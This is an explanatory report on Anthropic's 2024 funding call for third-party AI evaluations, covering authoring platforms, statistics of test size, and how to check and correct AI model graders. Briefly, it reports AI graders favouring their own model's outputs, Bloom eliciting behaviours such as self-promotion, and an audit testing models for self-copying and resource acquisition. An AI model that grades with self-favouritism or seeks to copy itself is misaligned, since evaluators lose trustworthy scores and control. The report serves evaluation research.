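# Anthropic's 2024 call to fund tools and methods for building AI evaluations

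## What Anthropic asked for, and why it saw a bottleneck

On 1 July 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, offered to pay outside organisations to build evaluations, which are repeatable tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It also offered to fund tools and methods for building them: platforms for experts who do not code, test sets for checking AI graders, and large controlled trials of people working with and without AI.

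Any evaluation has tasks, a way of running them and a way of scoring them. The tasks can range from multiple-choice questions to a simulated computer network that the model has to break into. Software called a harness usually gives the tasks to the model, records the answers and passes them to a scorer. Scoring a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing it with the correct letter, but scoring an open-ended answer, such as a plan for a laboratory experiment, requires a rubric (written criteria for a good answer) and a judge to apply it. The judge may be a human expert or another AI model, called a model grader.

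Anthropic needed evaluations because it had made promises that depended on their results. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023 for managing catastrophic risks, rested on if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a later review. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, keeps capability thresholds, but for future models it replaces fixed lists of safeguards with published reports in which the company argues its case on risk.

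### The call of July 2024

Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* sets out the offer. A third-party evaluation is one that an organisation other than the model's developer builds or runs. Anthropic had three priority areas:

- AI Safety Level assessments: tests for the dangerous capabilities in the scaling policy, such as cyberattack, help with chemical or biological weapons, and autonomous operation.
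- Advanced capability and safety metrics: harder science questions (Anthropic wanted tens of thousands), tests in more languages, tests of how well filters recognise harmful output, and measures of effects on society.
- Infrastructure, tools and methods for developing evaluations.

Anthropic made three requests under infrastructure, tools and methods. One was for platforms "that enable subject-matter experts without coding skills to develop strong evaluations" and export them in the usual formats. These might be templates that structure a test correctly, or tools that let an expert revise it quickly and learn whether it is robust.

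Anthropic also wanted datasets for testing model graders. Each dataset would contain questions, several sample answers, the rubric, and a ground-truth score for every answer, which is the score a reliable grader should give. Anthropic wrote that the main difficulty was making such a test set diverse and complex enough.

The remaining request was for uplift trials, controlled experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without access to a model. Anthropic hoped to run them regularly with thousands of participants. Such trials would need networks of motivated participants and software for running and analysing the experiments, and Anthropic offered to support both.

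Applicants filled in a form, and Anthropic reviewed proposals as they arrived. It promised "a range of funding options" suited to each project's needs and stage, and direct contact with its specialists, including the Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said that an evaluation usually takes several rounds of revision, which its staff could guide. It did not specify a total budget or grant sizes, or say who would own the finished work or whether the makers could publish it. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*, a trade-press article on the launch, noted that it was unclear how Anthropic would share the results with the industry.

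The call also listed ten principles of good evaluations, which Anthropic said it had learned through trial and error:

1. The test should be hard enough to matter, at the level of human experts or of the capabilities listed for ASL-3 and ASL-4.
2. The questions should not be in the model's training data, or the score may measure memory.
3. The test should run efficiently on existing infrastructure.
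4. More items are better, 1,000 or 10,000 in preference to 100, though small tests of high quality are valuable too.
5. Subject experts should write or review a test of expert performance.
6. Makers should consider formats other than multiple choice.
7. Human experts' scores should be available for comparison.
8. Makers should document how they built the test, and where possible use a common standard such as Inspect, the harness from the UK AI Security Institute.
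9. Makers should start with one to five tasks and read the model's transcripts before writing more.
10. A safety test should rest on a realistic threat model, so that a high score would convince experts that a major incident could follow.

Only two of the ten, on efficiency and number of items, are about speed or quantity, while the other eight concern whether people can trust the score.

### The argument for paying for tools

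Anthropic gave its reasons for funding tools in a few sentences scattered through the call. Put in order, they make roughly this argument:

1. Demand for good evaluations exceeds supply.
2. Making a good one takes subject knowledge, coding skill and experience with AI, and few people have all three.
3. Tools can supply part of that mix.
4. So money spent on tools yields more good evaluations than the same money spent on single tests.

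The conclusion is stronger than any Anthropic committed to, since the call also offered to fund individual tests. But paying for authoring tools makes little sense unless something like the conclusion is true.

Anthropic gave no figures for its claim about supply and demand, but its own experience offers some support. Its scaling policy at first required testing every three months, and the company later found that this schedule had led its teams to test often at the expense of more comprehensive tests and better methods. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its latest round had finished three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It then lengthened the interval to six months. The shortage of time was partly of Anthropic's own making, and one company's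 experience is weak evidence about the wider market. Still, if a leading developer with strong reasons to test its models struggled to test them thoroughly, smaller organisations probably found it no easier.

The evidence on skills is better, and most of it comes from *Challenges in evaluating AI systems*, an October 2023 post by Anthropic about its own difficulties. One difficulty was with BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a multiple-choice test of social bias along nine dimensions. Anthropic could not find a working open-source version, so one of its best engineers spent an uninterrupted week implementing and testing it. Creating BBQ had taken eight people about two person-years of work over six months.

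Anthropic also had trouble with ready-made collections of evaluations. BIG-bench is a set of 204 evaluations by more than 450 authors. Anthropic needed significant engineering effort to install it, could not run the whole set in a reasonable time, and found bugs in some of the tests, including a cut-down version of BBQ. It stopped using BIG-bench after the experiment. HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, required almost no engineering from Anthropic because a team at Stanford University chooses and runs the tests. But results for a new model could take months. HELM's organisers also prompted every model in the same way for consistency, without the dialogue format on which Anthropic had trained Claude. Anthropic thought this gave a misleading picture of the model.

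An outside audit took even more staff time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities such as acquiring resources and copying themselves. Anthropic had expected the audit to be straightforward, but ended up providing full-time scientific and engineering help, which took people away from its internal evaluations.

These examples show that evaluation takes a lot of work, but they are weaker evidence that coding is most of that work. Implementing BBQ took a week. Becoming convinced that it was a good measure of bias took months, because Anthropic had to run several similar tests and compare them. Creating it took two person-years, which Anthropic does not divide between writing questions and writing code. A tool that removed all the implementation work would have saved Anthropic the week. But every developer that wants to run BBQ has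 to repeat that work, and the same goes for installing BIG-bench, so a shared tool saves the time many times over. An authoring platform would not have helped much with the ARC audit, though. By Anthropic's account, ARC lacked knowledge of how to get a model to perform near its limits, and most people with that knowledge work inside AI companies.

Tools can supply part of what is needed to build evaluations, but concluding that they are the better investment assumes that this part is the bottleneck. If the constraint is instead experts' time, or the work of checking that a test is any good, easier coding just adds to the backlog of unchecked tests.

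### Volume and validity

Critics of the bottleneck argument can argue that the field is short of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A tool that doubles the number of tests does not improve their validity, and may make the good ones harder to find.

Much of Anthropic's case comes from its own experience. BBQ's bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means strong stereotypical bias and 0 means none. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, which the team took as progress. Then one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering the questions, and it turned out they were not. The code had run and the score was correct, but the team had misinterpreted it, because a model that declines every question also scores 0 even though it is useless.

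The tenth principle in the 2024 call contains a similar admission about safety tests. Anthropic wrote that most of the time when models had scored highly, experts concluded that a high score on that version of the test was not enough to worry them. In 2023, the company had also advised governments to fund one higher-quality evaluation rather than ten lower-quality ones. This does not quite contradict the later preference for 1,000 or 10,000 items, which is about the size of a single test. More items make a score less noisy, but they do not help if they test the wrong thing.

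By October 2023, Anthropic was already using its models to write multiple-choice evaluations in minutes, where people took days or months. The company warned that such tests could inherit the models' biases and fabrications. People still had to verify the results, so verification remained the bottleneck for these tests.

Anthropic did not ask only for more evaluations. Its request for no-code platforms included tools for checking whether a test is robust, and software can catch some of the failures described above. A platform that always reported how many questions a model had declined would have exposed the BBQ error on the first run. It could also try small formatting changes, which Anthropic had found could shift accuracy by about 5% on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects. But such software cannot easily show a biologist whether a high score means that someone could now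 build a weapon, because that requires a theory of how the harm would come about.

The other two requests address the objection more directly, so it weakens the case for them much less than the case for tools that make evaluations easier to write. Datasets with ground-truth scores help check whether graders' scores can be trusted. An uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model's help, which is closer to what a safety policy is about than a model's score on a quiz.

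At least one other funder, the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted both evaluation tools and valid tests. Its *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, open until April 2025, also covered evaluation infrastructure. The foundation invited applicants to move good existing tests onto Inspect, build tools for designing model graders, and write standards for human uplift studies. It would fund a new benchmark only if the benchmark had construct validity, meaning that high scores went with high performance in the real domain and low scores with poor performance.

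Events since 2024 have made the validity problem look larger. In its February 2026 review of the scaling policy, Anthropic said the science of evaluation could not settle whether some models had passed the thresholds. By then its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. In November 2026, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. More quick tests would not obviously have helped with either judgement.

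### A developer paying for tests of its own products

Another worry is that the money came from Anthropic. Open Philanthropy wrote that developers have incentives to play down the risks of their models, so relying on their own evaluation claims creates a conflict of interest. Paying outsiders to build the tests removes only part of that conflict. Under the 2024 terms, Anthropic chose the projects and its staff could advise on the design, so a grantee who hoped for more funding had a reason to keep the company happy.

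Such influence would be hard to detect in, for example, the difficulty of a test. Anthropic had a sound reason to ask for hard tests, since experts learn very little from a high score on an easy one. But a model passes a harder test later, and under the scaling policy a later pass could mean later safeguards. A company that wanted to delay safeguards would therefore also ask for hard tests, and nobody could tell which motive was behind the request by looking at the test.

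Developers know things that outside evaluators need. After the ARC audit, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's methods. ARC had reason to hold back, since auditors usually limit what they share to protect the test. This trade-off is unavoidable, and the contact with Anthropic's teams that the 2024 call offered probably made the tests better but less independent.

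The worry applies less to most of the tools than to the tests. A no-code platform or a dataset for checking graders doesn't itself evaluate Claude, and if it is public, anyone can use it to help evaluate any company's models. An uplift trial does produce findings about Claude, so it matters a good deal who designs it and who decides whether to publish the results.

### Later terms, and what is known of the grants

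Anthropic was much more explicit about its terms in August 2026, when it announced $5 million in grants for evaluations of how AI affects users' wellbeing, with a deadline of 21 September. Grantees also get access to models and technical support. They must work "fully independently" and publish the results as open-source projects that any developer can use. Vota (2026), in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*, gives further terms: awards are typically $500,000 to $1.5 million, Anthropic cannot veto or embargo findings, and grantees must disclose the funding in everything they produce. These terms address the two large gaps in the 2024 call, publication and control, but Anthropic still chooses the grantees.

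Anthropic's advice to applicants had also changed. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* begins with a clearly defined construct, meaning a precise statement of what the test measures and why it matters, and has separate entries on internal and external validity. Anthropic also asks makers to check model graders against human experts. The document suggests smaller tests than the 2024 principles did, with at least 100 distinct items for complex tests made of long conversations and at least 1,000 for simpler ones. Wellbeing is a different subject from weapons or cyberattack, so the two documents are not strictly comparable, but the later one devotes much more space to validity.

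Anthropic does not appear to have published who received grants under the 2024 call, how much it spent or what the work produced. It may have funded a good deal of work privately, or very little. It also supports a more open scheme, the AI Safety Fund, a fund of more than $10 million backed by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners as well. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names the recipients.

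Without such a list, a later project's resemblance to the call doesn't prove that the call funded it. *YourBench* (2025) presents a tool for making custom evaluation sets, which is close to what Anthropic had asked for. The paper acknowledges Anthropic's support, but that support consisted of credits from the External Researcher Access Program, a separate scheme.

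## Tools for experts who do not write code

A no-code platform like the one Anthropic asked for lets experts structure a test, export it, and find out whether it is robust. A harness such as Inspect is no substitute, because its users need to know Python. Even for programmers, developing and maintaining evaluations takes a lot of work. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive draw on eight months of maintaining more than 70 evaluations that outside contributors had written for Inspect. They needed a special scheme just to manage the contributions.

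### One test from start to finish

Suppose a clinical pharmacologist wants to know whether chatbots give safe advice about drug interactions. She starts with a question a patient might ask: "Can I take clarithromycin, an antibiotic, while I am on simvastatin for my cholesterol?" Then she writes a reference answer, which is no, because clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can build up and cause severe muscle damage. She adds that the patient should ask about pausing the statin or changing the antibiotic.

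Based on this answer, her rubric might give a reply one point each for advising against the combination, mentioning muscle damage and sending the patient back to the prescriber, and a total score of zero if it calls the combination safe. On a no-code platform, she would type the question, reference answer and rubric into a form, and the software would store them in separate fields.

Next she tries a handful of questions on several models and reads the transcripts. She may find that every model gets the simvastatin question right, because the warning is on the drug's label. She may also find that a model lost a point for suggesting a sensible alternative she forgot to list. So she adds the alternative to the rubric and rewrites the question the way patients talk, replacing the drug's name with "my cholesterol pill", so that a good reply has to ask which pill it is. After a few rounds, she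 writes the rest of the test. The programmer Simon Willison highlights a real test of advice on US food benefits that began in much the same way, with heavy use of the models and no code.

An export needs more than a spreadsheet of questions and answers, which covers only the items in an Inspect task. The task also needs a scorer and instructions for running the model. If the export leaves out the rubric, the next person to run the test has to invent their own scoring, and their results will not be comparable with the expert's.

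Automatic feedback could catch many problems. Software can count the items that a model declined or left blank, which were the problem in the BBQ episode. It can find duplicates, warn that there are too few items, and list the questions that every model gets right, which don't help distinguish between models. It can also list questions that weak models get right and strong models get wrong, often because the reference answer is wrong.

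But a test can pass all of these checks and still be useless. Two hundred questions about drug combinations that every pharmacy's software already blocks would pass, and only someone who knows the work would see that they hardly matter. *BenchBrowser* (2026) offers some help with a search tool that finds existing benchmark items relevant to a practitioner's use case. She can then see which situations the benchmarks miss, though she still has to know which situations to search for.

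### How many questions she needs

The number of questions determines how much of a score could be luck. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a score of 50%, where the margin is widest, this gives:

| Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 percentage points |
| 1,000 | about 3 points |
| 10,000 | about 1 point |

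With 100 questions, a six-point gap between two models may well be due to chance. Cutting the margin of error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many questions, so Anthropic's preference for 1,000 or 10,000 items means a lot of work for anyone who writes them by hand.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If the pharmacologist makes 1,000 items by rewording 100 drug pairs, she learns little more than she would from the original 100. The margin of error also covers only the random variation from which questions were sampled. If all her imaginary patients name both drugs clearly, 10,000 questions will give her a very precise estimate of how models respond to such patients, but no information about how they respond to patients who say "my cholesterol pill".

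### Three platforms

LLARS and LLM-FACETS, two open-source platforms from May 2026, both let people evaluate models in a browser without programming.

Steigerwald, Stieler and colleagues (2026) designed LLARS with practising counsellors for work on online counselling. Experts and developers write prompts together in a shared editor, and the software runs every combination of prompt, model and data item, so 50 email threads with two prompts and two models give 200 outputs. Human and model raters then score the outputs without knowing which model or prompt produced them, and the platform reports how closely the raters agree. In one project, five professionals and a model rated 253 email subject lines from 11 models. In interviews with the team that built LLARS, six domain experts and three developers said it was intuitive and saved considerable time, but the team reports no timings.

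LLARS is mainly for choosing the best model and prompt for a product. The pharmacologist could load her questions into it and have colleagues rate the answers, but she would not learn from it that her questions were too easy. Steigerwald and colleagues compare LLARS with eleven other tools on features such as shared editing, human rating and agreement statistics, but none of the features they compare checks the test items.

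*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of a clinical pharmacologist with drug-interaction questions. She uploads the questions and reference answers, picks a rubric and a panel of model graders, sorts the replies by score, and reads the graders' reasoning where they disagree. She has therefore done the hardest part, writing the questions and reference answers, before she uses the platform. The platform warns users if they pick fewer than two metrics for the same property, or if two such metrics correlate below 0.5. These are sensible checks on the scoring, but they don't cover the questions.

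One of the platform's metrics, faithfulness, is the share of an answer's claims that the source documents support. In a walkthrough, Lucas and colleagues explain a score of 0.6 as three claims out of five being *unsupported*, but by their own definition three are supported. If the people who built the platform can misread the score, a compliance officer can too, which is a reason not to rely on dashboards. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet run a formal study with users. The work's funder, Scriptor Artis, also sells an AI platform that LLM-FACETS offers as one of its optional model providers.

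Weval is older and closer to the 2024 request. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* describes it as a free platform where doctors, teachers and others turn their own criteria into tests. According to Weval's documentation, its Sandbox Studio editor lets people who do not program write questions and rubric points, try the test on live models at no cost, and then propose it for a public library. Rubric points can carry different weights, so the pharmacologist could make "advises against the combination" count for more than the rest. One drawback for her is that the library's tests are in the public domain, so anyone can download the questions, and they may end up in the next model's training data.

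| Platform | Structure | Export | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLARS | Shared prompt editor, ready-made rating scales | JSON and CSV files | Agreement between raters |
| LLM-FACETS | Upload of finished questions, custom rubric | Results as JSON or CSV | Warnings about metrics, disagreement between graders |
| Weval | Editor for questions and weighted rubric points | Weval's own "blueprint" format | Free trial runs on live models |

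None of the three appears to export a test to Inspect. Standardisation has gone further for results than for tests. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes a shared repository with results for nearly 5,800 models on 633 benchmarks. The repository makes scores easier to compare but does not let users move a test from one tool to another.

### Tests from a plain-language description

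Some tools also write the test. With Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. An auditor model then simulates the users and any software tools in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic says each idea takes minutes of hands-on work to test. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs so that people would see its results as independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now comes with more than 170 ready-made instructions.

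Petri looks for a broad range of problems, while its companion Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages in which a model studies the description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, plays them through with the target, and scores the results. The team produced four sets of tests for 16 models in a few days. To check the method, the team instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, and Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary ones for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as much.

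The pharmacologist could ask Bloom for 100 conversations in which a patient presses a chatbot to approve a risky drug combination. She would also get ratings of how varied and how valid the scenarios were. These ratings are closer to Anthropic's third function than anything on the browser platforms, although a model produces them. Bloom saves researchers a lot of engineering, but it is not really a no-code tool, because she would still have to edit a configuration file and run software from a code repository.

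### How experts and product teams evaluate models

Two studies from 2026 looked at what happens when people try to do this work, and neither found that coding was the main obstacle.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes the 12 weeks a researcher spent inside a three-person university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The developers found their own draft scoring criteria too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops with two teaching experts in each. The experts kept confusing judging the chatbot with judging the criteria that a model grader would apply to it. They edited the criteria in a shared document, where they could not see how a change affected the scores, so they mostly made small edits. One expert asked for live feedback on how edits changed the scores.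 The team later asked experts to score whole conversations, but the experts found this so tedious that the developers took it over.

Nobody had asked these experts to code. They lacked time, some understanding of how a model grader works, and a quick way to see what an edit did. A good platform could provide the last of these, so the study supports Anthropic's request for rapid iteration more than the emphasis on coding. But the study covers only one team at one university.

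van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on top of language models. Twelve of them began with informal "vibe checks", and 15 worked with domain experts. Thirteen struggled to define what good performance was, and 17 could not turn their results into improvements. One participant asked colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness (whether answers rest on the customer's documents), and got no better answer than that they would watch for trends.

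Seven of the 19 were software engineers or data scientists, so a lack of programming skill cannot explain much of this. Product teams and safety evaluators both find it hard to say what "good" means, although safety evaluators often need to know only whether a model has passed a threshold, not which component to repair.

### Tasks that need working software

A form is enough for questions and answers, but the pharmacologist's hospital would need more to test an AI agent that reads patient records and changes prescriptions. The test would need invented patients, a working copy of the prescribing system, a script that checks whether the agent changed the right prescription and nothing else, and a way to reset everything for the next run.

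AI models can now build much of an evaluation. *MANTRA* (2026) generates tests for tool-using agents from written procedure manuals, which are roughly similar in form to a hospital's prescribing rules. It produced 285 tasks in six domains. A logic solver checked them automatically, and human reviewers then removed a few faulty ones.

*BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) does the same for software engineering. A researcher describes the desired benchmark in plain language, and models turn the description into explicit search rules and a building plan. Agents then find suitable cases and build them, and the system reruns each one in a fresh environment. It built 198 of a planned 200 test cases across four kinds of task, at an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 each, and 180 met all the criteria. Some cases ran but were still flawed. When the researchers inspected 40 by hand, they found defective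 checking scripts in six.

### What is scarce when models write the code

AI models now write most of the code at leading AI laboratories, so experts have less need for a way to avoid programming. The need is mostly gone for a question-and-answer test like the pharmacologist's. She can describe the test to a coding agent and ask for an Inspect task, and the same agent can easily add the exports that the table above shows as missing.

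For harder tests, an agent that can write code may not be enough. Bouzenia and Pradel gave the same four descriptions to Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, and 10 of the 200 cases it delivered met all the criteria. They explain that separate sessions of a general agent interpret a description differently (one counts style changes as bugs, another does not) and build cases that work only on the original machine. BenchMeUp settles the rules first and tests every case afterwards, so its advantage seems to come from specification and checking.

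Checking answers and defining vague terms are both harder in medicine than in software. A bug fix can be checked with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Drug advice has no such built-in check, so someone with clinical knowledge has to supply one. BenchMeUp defined a "popular" project as one with at least 100 GitHub stars, which is fairly harmless. If an agent made a similar guess about what counts as a "serious" drug interaction, that guess would determine what the test measures.

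Letting models write the questions too is riskier. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models write 16,669 test items and kept 14,893 after filtering out those that were ambiguous, marked with the wrong answer or otherwise unusable. The share of rejected items ranged from 3.5% to 14.1% across models. Models' skill at answering questions correlated only loosely with their skill at writing them (about 0.37). Zheng and colleagues warn that many tests look hard because their items are broken, citing a correlation of −0.62 between a model's share of rejected items and how well its remaining items separate strong models from weak ones. The warning is plausible, but that correlation is based on six models and nearly disappears without the best of them, GPT-5 mini. Most of the models that wrote items were small or fast ones from 2025, and today's best models probably make fewer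 mistakes.

A subtler problem, which better models will not necessarily fix, is that a test's results depend partly on which model writes and runs it. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions for Bloom, the political slant of the questions varied by model. When they changed the model that conducted the conversations, the measured strength of one odd behaviour fell from about six points to one on a ten-point scale. A model may also share blind spots with the model it is testing. Asked for 1,000 questions on drug interactions, it will tend to produce the well-known pairs, which other models can also answer, and leave out the odd cases that worried the pharmacologist.

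A specialist would do better to supply the situations herself and have a model write variations and format them. She would still have to check the results. At three minutes per question, reading 1,000 questions takes 50 hours, and a coding agent does not shorten that.

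## Using AI models to score answers

If the pharmacologist runs 1,000 checked questions on ten models, she gets 10,000 replies to mark. Reading them at three minutes each would take 500 hours. Simple text matching would not work, because a good reply to the simvastatin question might be "Best to avoid that. Ask your doctor about stopping the cholesterol pill for the week", which shares few words with her reference answer. The grader has to understand the reply, so evaluators often use an AI model.

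The harness sends the grader the question, the reply, the rubric and sometimes a reference answer. The grader checks the reply against each criterion separately, often giving a sentence of reasoning. The harness then adds up the points and averages them over all the questions. The reply above gets two points out of three because it advises against the combination and refers the patient back to the doctor, but doesn't mention muscle damage.

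Other replies are harder to mark. "Plenty of people take both, but mention it to your pharmacist" could count as calling the combination safe, which scores zero under her rubric, or as sending the patient to a professional, which might earn a point. She would probably give it zero. If the grader gives every such reply a point, the models will look safer than they are, and she can't detect the error from the scores alone.

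### Testing the graders

In 2024 Anthropic therefore asked for tests of the graders themselves. It thought reliable grading against complex rubrics would remove bottlenecks across the field. Each of the four parts it wanted in a dataset has a purpose:

- **Questions**, from many fields across the datasets, because a grader that is reliable on computer code may be poor on drug advice.
- **Several sample answers to each question.** The grader then has to tell good, bad and borderline answers to the same question apart, and can't do well just by noticing which questions are easy.
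- **A ground-truth score for each answer.** Without one, evaluators can only compare graders with each other, and the graders may all make the same mistake.
- **The rubric behind those scores.** If the expert and the grader used different criteria, a disagreement tells us nothing about the grader's skill.

### What an agreement rate can hide

Suppose the pharmacologist marks 100 replies as pass or fail, and a grader marks the same replies:

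| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 75 | 5 |
| Expert fails | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 85 of the 100, which sounds good. But both of them pass most replies, so they would often agree by luck. The expert passes 80% and the grader 85%. If they handed out passes at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% of replies. Cohen's kappa discounts this chance agreement:

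kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is low here mostly because the grader misjudges bad replies. It passes 75 of the 80 good replies, so its sensitivity is about 94%, but it fails only 10 of the 20 that give bad drug advice, so its specificity is 50%.

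Suppose the grader has the same error rates on two models whose true pass rates are 80% and 40%. It passes 94% of each model's good replies and half of the bad ones, so it reports pass rates of 85% and 67.5%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 17.5. If these were an old and a new model on a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer would see less than half of the real increase.

The errors can be corrected on average with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

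true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the weaker model this gives (0.675 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.9375 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.40, the correct value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula for model graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the grader's error rates and the sample of questions.

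That uncertainty can be large. The pharmacologist estimated the specificity from only 20 bad replies. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected 40% has a margin of error of about 30 points either way, no matter how many more replies the grader marks. If half of her 100 replies had been bad, the margin would be about 20 points. So a dataset for testing graders needs plenty of bad answers, and a random sample of a good model's replies won't contain many. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten good and ten bad answers, then collecting more of whichever kind would reduce the margin of error most.

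### When the correction fails

The formula fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because it then divides by zero. Such a grader passes good and bad answers at the same rate, so its scores contain no information about answer quality. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and explicitly excludes this case. When the sum is close to 1, small mistakes in the estimated error rates cause large mistakes in the corrected score.

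A more common problem is that the grader's error rates differ between models. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good answers changes, as it did in the example, but the grader must pass bad answers at the same rate for every model. Suppose the weaker model, with a true pass rate of 40%, writes more fluently, and the grader passes 70% of its bad answers. The grader then reports a pass rate of 79.5%. The formula, still using the old specificity of 50%, adjusts this to 67%, which places the model above one with a true pass rate of 60%.

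Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. He measured a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the formula's denominator, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. On mathematics, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. On biology, it scored 0.09 for Gemma's and 0.38 for Qwen's, and a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive.

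Fiedler advises evaluators to estimate the grader's quality separately for each model before they trust a corrected comparison. So the public datasets Anthropic wanted can help the pharmacologist choose a grader, but they can't give her the grader's error rates on her own rubric and on next month's models. She still has to mark a sample of each model's replies herself. This is far less work than marking 10,000 replies, but she has to repeat it for every new model.

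### How well graders match experts

Several benchmark makers have published small tests of their graders along with the benchmark. For *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI can replicate AI research papers, the researchers marked attempts at five papers by hand on each rubric item and compared five models' marks with their own. They chose o3-mini as the most cost-effective grader, with an F1 score of 0.83 at $66 a paper.

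F1 is a popular measure that combines the share of the grader's passes that are correct with the share of good answers it passes. It can make a lenient grader look better than it is, because it doesn't count the bad answers the grader correctly fails. The grader in the worked example has an F1 of 0.91 on passes, even though it passes half of the bad replies.

This matters for *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark of research planning. Two people marked 30 plans against yes-or-no questions, and a third settled their disagreements. The best grader, GPT-5, reached an F1 of 0.937, but every model tested was too lenient, giving more wrong passes than wrong fails. *L2-Bench* (2026), on language teaching, is more informative because it also reports kappa. On 48 tasks with 875 criteria, its best grader agreed with the human raters 91.1% of the time, with an F1 of 0.942 and a kappa of 0.746. This grader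 did much better than the pharmacologist's, although their F1 scores are close.

*PLawBench* (2026), a legal benchmark, had three legal experts grade each response in a pilot covering at least a tenth of the questions. It then picked as its grader the model whose scores correlated best with the experts'. Correlation is a poor way to detect leniency, since a model that scored every answer ten points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

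Each of these tests covers one field, and most are small. They are good enough for choosing a grader for one benchmark, but they fall far short of the "extensive datasets across diverse domains" that Anthropic called for in 2024.

Rubric design also affects the results. In *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests understanding of research papers, graders did better when they scored each quality separately, because one odd score then didn't affect the others. Decimal scores also matched human judgements better than whole numbers, which bunched together. In its August 2026 guidance for the wellbeing grants, Anthropic likewise suggests splitting a broad quality into separate dimensions, but with a pass or fail on each. Pass-or-fail marks lose some detail, but they let evaluators count wrong passes and wrong fails directly, which they need for the correction.

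### Making answers worse on purpose

Expert marks are expensive, but a grader can be partly tested without them by damaging a text and checking whether its score falls. Dejl and Pearson (2026), in *EvalSense*, did this with clinical notes that models had written from 120 conversations between doctors and patients. A model rewrote the notes in three ways, keeping the meaning, making minor changes to the content, or changing the meaning significantly. A good scoring method should rank the three versions in that order.

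Dejl and Pearson compared 13 methods. For the eight that used a language model as the judge, or to ask and answer questions about the note, average correlations with the right order ranged from 0.92 to 0.999. The other five, which measure the similarity between the note and a reference text, had average correlations of only 0.05 to 0.43.

This is strong evidence against using those similarity measures for clinical notes, but weaker evidence for the model graders, because three widely spaced levels of damage are easy to put in order. A grader that passed half of all bad notes could still do well on the test if it gave worse notes lower scores on average. The test is an easy way to reject bad methods, but methods that pass still need to be checked against experts.

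### Models that grade their relatives

Anthropic lists "Circular AI-as-judge", in which a model grades itself or a related model, among the common faults of evaluations. It suggests using a different model as the grader, calibrating it against expert labels, reporting how closely the two agree, and having people read a sample of transcripts.

Dejl and Pearson's results show hints of such favouritism. As a grader, Qwen3 14B ranked its own clinical notes first out of six models, with both a brief and a detailed prompt, and no other method ranked Qwen3 14B first. Gemma 3 27B also ranked a Gemma model first each time, but that ranking may have been correct, since methods running on Llama often agreed. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own notes last. The damage test would not have revealed any of this, because graders in that test never compare different models' work.

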